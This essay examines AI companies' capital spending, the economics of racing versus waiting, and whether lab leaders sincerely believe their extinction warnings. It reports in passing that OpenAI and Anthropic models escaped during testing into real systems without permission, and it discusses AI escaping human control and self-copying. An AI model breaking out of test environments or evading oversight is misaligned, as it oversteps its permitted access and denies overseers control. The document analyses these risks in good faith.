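On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (July 2024), an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, whether the industry was about to build more computing capacity than it could use. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", because any excess equipment would last a long time and Google could use it elsewhere in the business. Earlier in the call he said that AI models were "all kind of converging" on similar basic abilities, and that the next gains would come from products built on top of them. He evidently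 did not expect one company's model to become much better than the others, at least not soon.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar comparison in September 2025, but the prize he had in mind was superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. He told the journalist Alex Heath it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). "Misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, he said, but "the risk is higher on the other side". If superintelligence came sooner than expected, a company that had built too slowly would be "out of position" for what he thought would be the most important technology in history (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and other infrastructure through 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

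Both men were weighing the risk of wasting money against the risk of losing their company's position. Neither comparison included the possibility that the technology works and then kills the company's customers, staff and shareholders.

### The bill in 2026

The companies have since spent on the scale that Zuckerberg described. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon was the largest spender, at $78.7 billion, much of it for warehouses and deliveries as well as computing. The other three reported these figures:

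| | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, July–September 2026 | $51.4 billion | $45.2 billion | $34.9 billion |
| As a share of revenue | 40% | 49% | 54% |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | $18.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Capital spending expected for all of 2026 | $195–205 billion | about $170 billion | $135–145 billion |

Alphabet and Meta were spending more than their businesses brought in, and they expected to spend more still. Over the previous twelve months the four companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment), down from $209 billion a year earlier. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites a forecast that industry-wide spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027.

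Meta is paying for part of this by taking money from its virtual reality business, which Zuckerberg considered as important as AI when he tried to buy DeepMind.

At Meta and Alphabet, investors who dislike the spending can do little except sell their shares. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority at Alphabet. 罗 reported that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 9% in after-hours trading when it published its results in October. The company left its spending plans unchanged.

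Executives often say the pace of investment is imposed on them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence on the companies' investor calls, found none for Amazon or Google that quarter. But in July, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Alphabet's managers said they allocated computing power to frontier AGI work first, then to Search, YouTube and Cloud.

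### The value of waiting

A company that is unsure whether an investment will be profitable can often do better by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). An opportunity to invest, which economists call a "real option", resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later without having to. Investing now uses up the option, so its value is part of the cost of investing. A real option has value when the investment is hard to reverse, its return is uncertain, and the company will know more if it waits.

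Suppose a company can build a data centre for $100 billion. Demand for AI will turn out strong or weak with equal probability, and the company will find out in a year. The data centre is worth $180 billion if demand is strong and $60 billion if it is weak. In billions of dollars, building now is worth

0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20.

That is a profit, and an ordinary investment appraisal would approve it. If the company waits, it misses the first year's earnings, worth $10 billion when demand is strong, but it builds only if demand is strong. Waiting is worth

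0.5 × (170 − 100) = 35.

So the company should wait, even though building now is profitable. Waiting avoids a 50% chance of losing $40 billion but carries a 50% chance of missing $10 billion in earnings, which leaves the company $15 billion better off on average.

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the data centre would be worth either $200 billion or $40 billion, building now is still worth $20 billion, but waiting is worth $45 billion. An executive who says nobody knows how AI will turn out is therefore giving a reason to wait, unless something else favours building now.

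A rival can do that. Suppose there is a probability *r* that another company takes the market during the year and leaves nothing for latecomers, and that building now would prevent this. Waiting is then worth (1 − *r*) × 35:

| Chance that a rival takes the market | Value of waiting | Gain over building now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 15 |
| 20% | 28 | 8 |
| 43% | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 14 | −6 |

Formal models of the race rest on this same incentive to go first, but here that incentive has to outweigh the value of the information gained by waiting. A start-up facing a one-in-five chance of losing the market should still wait.

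A company in Google's position has more to lose. Suppose that if demand is strong and a rival gets there first, the company also loses $200 billion from its existing business, because its customers leave. Waiting is now worth

(1 − *r*) × 35 − *r* × 0.5 × 200 = 35 − 135*r*,

which falls below 20 once *r* exceeds 11%. The established company should build at once in conditions where the start-up should wait. Pichai said that underinvesting was the greater risk "for us here", and for a company with a search engine to protect that may well have been right, even if AI was no more promising for Google than for anyone else.

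### Computers can be resold

Pichai's point about reusing equipment also weakens the case for waiting. If demand is weak but the company can recover $90 billion from the data centre, not $60 billion, by selling the capacity or using it for other products, building now is worth

0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 90 − 100 = 35.

That equals the value of waiting, even without a visible rival. Waiting helps firms avoid mistakes, but a mistake that costs only $10 billion is hardly worth avoiding.

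In 2026 the companies had no trouble finding uses for their computers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that revenue from Azure, its cloud service, rose 48% in a year and that business customers had contracted for $677 billion of future purchases. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. Google was so short of capacity that it served its large customers using other companies' data centres, including those of SpaceX, an AI competitor.

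Selling spare capacity might not work so well when a company needs to do it. Google would have spare capacity mainly if demand for AI had disappointed, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would then have spare capacity too, so the resale value of data centres would be at its lowest. Some of the demand also comes from the race. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computers by 2033, as Herrera reported, and if companies like Anthropic slowed down or failed, their suppliers would have to find other customers.

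The equipment also ages quickly. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly chips (陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*). About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. It expects its data centres to last seven to forty years, and a building with a power supply is probably the easiest part to put to another use.

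Pichai made his argument when Alphabet was spending about $13 billion a quarter. Alphabet has since quadrupled its quarterly spending and signed contracts for much more. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031, which matches the $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that Alphabet described to investors. Some of those contracts may let Alphabet cancel or delay. To the extent that they do not, Alphabet has given up its real option to respond to bad news over the next few years.

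### A place at the frontier

Zuckerberg's "out of position" describes a different kind of loss. A company can sell a data centre it does not need, but on his account it may not be able to buy back a lost place at the front of AI research. The hurry to build comes almost entirely from the belief that a company that falls behind will stay behind. Suppose instead that the established company could always catch up, and save its old business, by spending an extra $30 billion. With strong demand it would make $40 billion (170 − 130) even if its rival had gone first, and with weak demand it would build nothing. Waiting would then be worth $20 billion even with a rival certain to go first, which is no less than building now.

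The record since 2022 does not support that belief very well. Google was behind after ChatGPT's release but recovered. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) describes its standing among frontier companies as improved. Meta came later still, calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in October 2026 (Meta, 2026), nearly four years after ChatGPT and more than a year after Zuckerberg's remark.

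Google and Meta had enormous advertising profits to pay for their recovery, whereas a start-up that fell a year behind might not find investors for a second attempt. Meta's entry was still expensive, and its capital spending for 2026 alone will be at least $135 billion. Its Muse model is not yet profitable. Meta told investors that the model needs a great deal of computing power and that the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

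### Leaving out extinction

A company as large as these would change its decision for quite a small risk of disaster, even if it counted nothing but its own market value. Take the established company with a 20% chance of losing the market if it waits. Waiting is worth 35 − 27 = 8, so it gains 12 by building now. If the whole company is worth $4 trillion, a disaster that destroyed it would cost 4,000. Waiting becomes the better choice if it would lower the chance of such a disaster by more than

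12 / 4,000 = 0.3 percentage points.

The most worried leaders of AI companies talk about a 10% or greater chance of existential catastrophe. Waiting would have to lower the risk by far more for a $20 billion start-up than for a giant before the company's own value affected the calculation, so the giants ought to be more cautious. But if a rival would create the same danger during the year of waiting, the delay wouldn't lower the risk, and the company's value would drop out of the calculation, as it does in Tan's model.

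Google and Microsoft acknowledge that AI might escape human control, but they treat this as a question of how to build AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August 2026, said in an interview that Google would never entirely remove human supervision, so that systems more capable than people do not get out of control. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) also reports him as saying that reaching AGI first remains Google's long-term aim. In September 2026, Microsoft published a code under which its own models are not to resist or evade human control. Such rules may reduce the danger, but a company that expected them to fail one time in ten would still need to ask whether to go ahead. The companies show no sign of asking this in what they tell investors about their spending.

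### How much would the winner take?

The belief that a company that falls behind will stay behind is strongest among people who expect a winner-take-all market. One argument for expecting such a market is that training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the company with the most customers pays the least per customer. Few companies can spend $100 billion a year, but at least four can, and Anthropic and OpenAI have their own investors and can rent computers from those four. So far, high fixed costs have produced a market with a handful of large companies, as they did in aircraft and computer chips.

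Those companies remain close competitors. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini app, which started well behind ChatGPT, has reached a billion users. ChatGPT's early popularity did not keep competitors out, perhaps because customers can switch chatbots in a minute or use several at once.

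A second argument for the spending is the potential revenue. Keep the Future Human, an essay against building AGI, says that AGI is worth more to companies than other AI because it "can directly, one-for-one, replace workers". An employer that pays little for a tool to help its staff might pay thousands of dollars a year for something that does a worker's job. Wages are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion. If wages are half of it and AI companies collected 5% of that half, the companies would take in $2.5 trillion a year, more than three times what the four largest spenders expect to invest in 2026.

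Companies could rationally spend what they are spending now even if they expected to share the market. Five companies with equal shares of $2.5 trillion would each collect $500 billion a year, more than Alphabet's whole revenue in 2025. Pichai's remarks in 2024 suggest that he did expect to share it. Winner-take-all thinking is therefore not needed to explain the size of the investment, though it does more to explain why companies feel they cannot wait a year.

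Competition may also pass much of the value of replaced labour on to customers. In March 2023 OpenAI charged developers $30 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to its best model, GPT-4, and $60 for every million they got back. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a far more capable model released in November 2026, costs $3 and $15, according to 羅. The cost of a finished task has fallen less, because newer models generate many more tokens as they reason. If several companies can supply an AI that does a $50,000 job, they will cut its price towards the cost of running it, and the employer will keep most of the difference.

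Falling prices have not yet ruined any company's margins. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 36%. But it earned that while computing power was scarce, and the companies are spending more than $700 billion this year to ease that shortage.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading companies can charge. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models. Customers who can wait some months for the newest abilities can then get them for little more than the cost of the computers. However, the leading companies hold back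 some of their strongest models, so their real lead may be longer than the gap between released models.

Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg argued for open-source AI in an August 2026 essay because control of superintelligence might otherwise become too concentrated, leaving everyone else worse off. He evidently takes seriously the possibility that a single winner could dominate. Meta also has an obvious interest in preventing that, since it has only just reached the frontier.

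### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Scale and cheap labour could make a company very rich, but the most plausible way for a small lead to become permanent is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. If two laboratories follow the same path three months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as its rival. The leader could also keep its best model for its own researchers, so that rivals could not copy it or learn from it.

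Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of its own progress within two months. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code. As Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment by the organisation.

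In an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and linked it to faster releases (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in a few months.

The statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, which can be a major factor in progress without making progress accelerate. Research may be getting harder about as fast as AI makes researchers more productive, in which case the index would rise steadily even as AI did more of the work. Four releases in a few months also don't necessarily mean that ability is improving faster, because a company can divide the same progress into smaller steps or sell the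 same advance at several prices.

Knowing that 88% of changes needed a person is useful, but it is not enough to determine how large the effect is. If those changes took as long as they used to, and the other 12% took no time at all, the work would go at most 1/0.88 times as fast, a gain of 14%. Steering an AI usually takes less time than writing the code, so the true gain could be much larger. But writing code is only part of AI research. Researchers also run experiments, and if an AI suggested ten times as many, they would still need the chips to run them.

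The October account deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figures for the size of the effect. However, it is only a snapshot, and companies could have reasons to play down self-improvement to avoid regulation or play it up to attract customers. On this evidence, a company that paused for a year in 2026 would fall roughly a year behind, and with Google's or Meta's money it could probably catch up. But a board can decide to hurry even if it thinks a runaway lead is unlikely, as in the example of the established company, where an 11% chance of losing the market for good was enough.

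## Do company leaders believe their own warnings?

Google, Microsoft and Meta hardly mention human extinction when they explain their spending to investors. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have warned for years that the technology they are building could cause it. If they do not believe their own warnings, their behavior needs little explanation, because a company that sees no danger in AGI has ordinary commercial reasons to build it.

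Observers explain the warnings in four main ways, which lead to different expectations about how the leaders should behave:

- The warnings are marketing, or a bid for rules that would suit the companies. Leaders should then start warning once they have something to sell, and should avoid warnings that cost them anything.
- The leaders are sincere. They should then have said the same before they had companies, say it in private too, and sometimes give something up because of it.
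- The leaders believe the warnings in the abstract but discount them in daily decisions. They should then talk frankly about extinction in interviews, yet release products and fight regulation much as other companies do.
- The danger is not real. Systems should then stay under control as they become more capable, and leaders who understand this should be calm in private.

### Musk's letter and Musk's company

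Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a Future of Life Institute open letter dated 22 March 2023 that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that covered "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly.

Musk had registered an AI company of his own 13 days before the date on the letter. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* cites a Nevada filing of 9 March that lists him as sole director. The filing surfaced only in April, after he had signed the letter (eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*). When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the 2026 trial why he had not disclosed the company, Musk said it was "just an open, non-binding letter" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). He also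 agreed that his worry about the profit motive undermining safety applied to xAI. The judge had told his lawyers that "despite these risks" their client was building a company in the same field (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

Musk had given his reasons in July 2023, on the day he launched xAI. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he planned to make the AI "maximally curious", because he thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find it more interesting with people in it. He preferred this to programming in a morality, which somebody would have to choose and which might turn into its opposite. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent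 A.I*, reported that Musk believed a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity. Curiosity seems like weak protection, since people experiment on animals that interest them.

Musk could have sincerely wanted everyone to stop while preparing to compete if they did not. The URL of a Fortune (2023) article from that June indicates that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause. But his signature is poor evidence that he was sincere, because his new company had nothing close to GPT-4. A six-month pause would not have hurt it and would have given it time to catch up.

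Musk's reason for joining the race is also weaker than it sounds. A newcomer that is unlikely to win mostly makes its competitors hurry, and he testified in 2026 that xAI would probably not be the first to reach AGI.

Musk may have had a simpler motive. In July 2025 he said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it was not (Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Hinton told Bostrom something similar about the prospect of discovery.

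### A sentence that cost nothing

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI two months after the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released it on 30 May 2023 (Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)) with more than 350 signatures (The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*). Legg, Sutskever and two co-founders of xAI also signed (Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*). The organisers wanted to show worried experts how many others shared their concern.

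The statement calls for the world to make the risk a priority but asks nothing specific of any company. The March letter asked for a pause, and no executive of a major AI company backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The letter quoted OpenAI's own suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now". Pichai called the pause "sort of a collective action problem", while Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times that it was "not plausibly implementable", Fortune reported.

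A free signature should change an observer's mind only a little. Suppose he thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or to be marketing, and that 90% of sincere leaders would sign such a statement but so would 60% of marketers. Once the leader has signed, the probability that he is sincere is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the leader instead made a sacrifice that only 10% of sincere leaders and 1% of marketers would make, the probability that the leader is sincere would rise to 91%. Leaders' statements from before they had a company to promote, and their sacrifices since, should therefore be stronger evidence of sincerity than the May statement.

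### The odds they have given

If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to a book that argues against building superintelligence, quotes what Altman wrote on the subject in 2015. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites later remarks by Altman and Amodei. With those of Legg, Musk and Hubinger, they make up this record:

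| Who and when | Words | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | DeepMind was a year old |
| Altman, February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | **Before OpenAI existed** |
| Altman, June 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | **Before OpenAI existed**, but he was planning it |
| Altman, 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | OpenAI was selling ChatGPT |
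| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% for something "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Running Anthropic |
| Musk, July 2023 | "the bad scenario is not 0%" | Launching xAI |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | Leading alignment science at Anthropic |

Altman's 2015 remarks are the only ones in the table made before the speaker's own company existed. Legg spoke after co-founding DeepMind, but the company had no product to promote, and he was answering questions for a website whose readers already worried about AI. Musk became more specific in March 2024, when he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%.

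These figures do not all measure the same thing. Legg's applies only if somebody builds human-level AI badly, and Amodei's includes disasters that some people would survive. Hubinger's covers only the chance that everyone dies in the next ten years, so he is more pessimistic than someone at the bottom of Amodei's range.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent a total of three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

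According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

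Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing very capable AI, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

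Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He still had equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, so it is hard to see his resignation as a way of promoting either company. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, mostly left after years of work, when they presumably already owned their stock.

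His sacrifice is good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence about the people he worked for. He said that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. This is one man's account, but Axios journalists who talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months also found them increasingly frightened. Marks gave no figures for his claim about seniority. A proper survey of staff would be better evidence, but Anthropic's staff would be unrepresentative, because the company has long presented itself as the one most concerned with safety and probably attracts people who worry about AI.

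According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had already made Coxon's argument at least four times since 2023, and several researchers had resigned with similar warnings, mostly about OpenAI. One would expect such resignations if the fear inside the companies is real, but most of the people who share it, including Hubinger and Marks, have stayed.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In 2023 the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant wrote that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy". Investors might want a share of a machine powerful enough to end the world. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a political motive. Social media companies had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it, and AI companies could do the same. Rules that require expensive tests and lawyers would also be easier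 for OpenAI to meet than for a new competitor.

The warnings are older than the companies' products, which counts against the view that the warnings are just marketing. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in If Anyone Builds It, researchers with no company to promote were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky and Soares told Altman and Musk, before the two men founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to make AI systems ever larger.

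Altman's 2015 remarks, however, were not entirely free of commercial motive. Musk already feared AI, and within months of the remarks Altman asked him to back a new laboratory. A public warning about superintelligence would have helped Altman win over Musk and researchers who shared Musk's fears, even if it did not attract ordinary customers.

If talk of extinction were an effective way to sell AI, other executives with at least as much to gain from exciting investors would have had reason to use it too. Instead, they played the danger down. Nadella said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI's workings to those of a microwave oven. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

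Altman also talked about extinction less as OpenAI had more to sell. In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, he told Congress about privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other concerns but left out the threat to humanity's existence, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. That November he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" does not mention the possibility. He may have changed his mind, or told each audience what it wanted to hear. Neither explanation fits the theory that he invented the danger to win over investors and legislators, because he would then have had the most reason to stress it in Congress.

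Hubinger's reply to Coxon is even harder to explain as advertising. As Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Hubinger, who was responsible for its alignment research, said that the company did not yet know how to control what it was trying to build. Critics told Axios that such talk raises valuations and invites regulation that would favour the two companies. It might, but few businesses would choose to tell future shareholders that their main safety problem is unsolved.

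The companies' lobbying gives more reason to doubt their leaders' sincerity. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, one of the first serious attempts to impose binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Meta's opposition was consistent with what Zuckerberg had said about the danger, but OpenAI's was at odds with Altman's warnings. A company can honestly object to a particular bill, but a leader who thought extinction a real possibility ought to accept some badly drafted rules to get binding ones. Musk supported the bill even though it would probably have covered xAI's largest models, which is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature on the pause letter.

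Marketing probably affects how and when leaders describe the danger, but it does not explain why they described it before they had products, or why staff give up money over it.

### Perhaps there is no danger

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. He argues that language models will not lead to superintelligence because they lack a working understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into a machine's goals. His first argument applies only to machines with those weaknesses, and he has spent years working on designs that would overcome them. The second must hold for every powerful system that anyone builds, including those built in a hurry.

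In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They argue that an AI that interpreted its instructions disastrously would fail at small tasks first, so nobody would trust it with large ones. They regard a takeover by misaligned AI as speculative and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than focus only on preventing that one.

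Slow adoption protects people from AI that customers must trust before they use it, but less so from systems still in the laboratory. Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. These incidents were far less serious than extinction, but they happened before any cautious customer could have refused to use the models.

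Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, blames those incidents more narrowly on one kind of AI agent, which has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision. He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, although he expects them to do harm. He proposes that companies stop developing the dangerous kind, and thinks this would cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost none of their expected revenue. That seems optimistic, because both companies want AI that can do an employee's job, and such an agent has to work unsupervised for long periods.

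Scepticism about the danger is enough to explain why leaders who share it, such as Huang and LeCun, go ahead. But a founder who believes he has a 10% chance of killing his family needs another reason, even if the true chance is zero. Newport, who doesn't doubt the leaders' sincerity, offers one. He suspects that people such as Altman and Amodei hold a "salvation ideology", in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. People who believed that might accept a great deal of risk for the sake of the better outcome. Newport says he is guessing, and his theory is hard to test because nearly anything an enthusiastic founder says about curing disease would seem to confirm it.

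### Belief and daily decisions

Häggström believes the leaders know the risk, given how often they have talked about it. He thinks four things keep them going: the belief that someone else will build AGI if they don't, the belief that humanity needs their company to build it first, a "macho" confidence that they can handle alignment in time, and short-term commercial incentives. He compares the first and last motives to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do it. He warns that speculating about other people's psychology can be unfair, and insists that explaining the leaders' behavior does not excuse it.

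A belief about the next decade can easily drop out of a decision about next week. Suppose a company's leader accepts a 10% chance that its work will kill everyone within ten years, and the company will make 100 important decisions in that time. If each carries the same risk *x*, then

1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.10,

so *x* is about 0.1%. At any one meeting the danger looks like one chance in a thousand, with no agreed way of measuring it, while a rival's new model is already on sale. An executive could approve all 100 decisions without ever feeling that he had accepted a 10% risk. Yet with eight billion people alive, each approval carries an expected toll of about eight million deaths.

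Häggström finds an example in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The company's researchers concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. He compares this with a study of whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, in which the physicists thought disaster very unlikely but called for further work, even though the test had already gone ahead. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4 was right, but a company that releases a model before finishing the research on its risks will do the same with a more dangerous one.

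Incentives can also affect what people believe. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can build a case that seems reasonable to them. This is called motivated reasoning, and it differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. A leader can reason this way and still keep a high p(doom), because the error may be about something harder to check, such as how reckless his rivals are.

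Coxon, who saw this at first hand, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. A small exaggeration of a rival's risk is enough to make a company think it should compete when it should withdraw. Suppose AGI would carry a 10% risk of extinction if the company built it first and a 15% risk if its rival did, and each has an even chance of being first. The company's presence then reduces the risk by 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 percentage points. If the hurry it causes adds 5 points, it raises the risk by 2.5 points overall and should withdraw. But if its leaders put the rival's risk at 25%, they will credit themselves with a reduction of 7.5 points and conclude that they are lowering the overall risk by 2.5 points.

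People whose salaries, shares and life's work depend on continuing to build AGI have strong reasons to make that mistake, and nobody can correct them by measuring how much risk a rival poses. Sutskever and Brockman recognized a similar mistake in themselves in 2017, when they admitted to Musk that money had swayed them.

Stanciuc calls the companies' position a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes that stopping alone would help. This treats their sincerity fairly but accepts their view of their rivals without testing it. People may also stay for reasons other than motivated reasoning. Hubinger may have judged correctly that alignment research is more useful inside Anthropic than outside it, and someone who sincerely believes in the risk might rationally build AGI if they expected enough benefit from success.

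## How much risk of death might a person accept?

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more could still rationally want AGI built, if he expects life to be enough better when it works. Suppose AGI would kill him at once with probability δ and would otherwise succeed. Let *U*₀ be the value to him of the rest of his life without AI and *U*₁ its value with AI, and count death as zero. He gains by accepting the risk if (1 − δ)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, so the largest risk worth taking is

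δ\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

If AI makes life a tenth better, the limit is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. To accept a 10% risk, a person must expect life to be at least 11% better. To accept a 25% risk, the top of Amodei's range, he must expect it to be at least a third better. Many people might expect that much from a technology that could cure most diseases, but *U* measures wellbeing, not money, and it is hard to say how much wellbeing AI could add.

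### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, began with wealth. He supposed that AI raises the growth of consumption from 2% a year, roughly the American rate for the past 150 years, to 10%. He measured wellbeing by a formula that economists often use,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ),

where *c* is a person's consumption, with today's American average set at 1. The number γ, called risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

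The constant *ū* makes life better than death, and Jones chose it to match official values of life. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left has a life valued at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is roughly six times average consumption. Wellbeing today is therefore 6 on this scale, and the formula gives these values for richer people:

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
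| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7, so nobody should accept more than a 14% risk of death (1 − 6/7) to get infinite wealth. When γ is 1, any risk short of certain death would be worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

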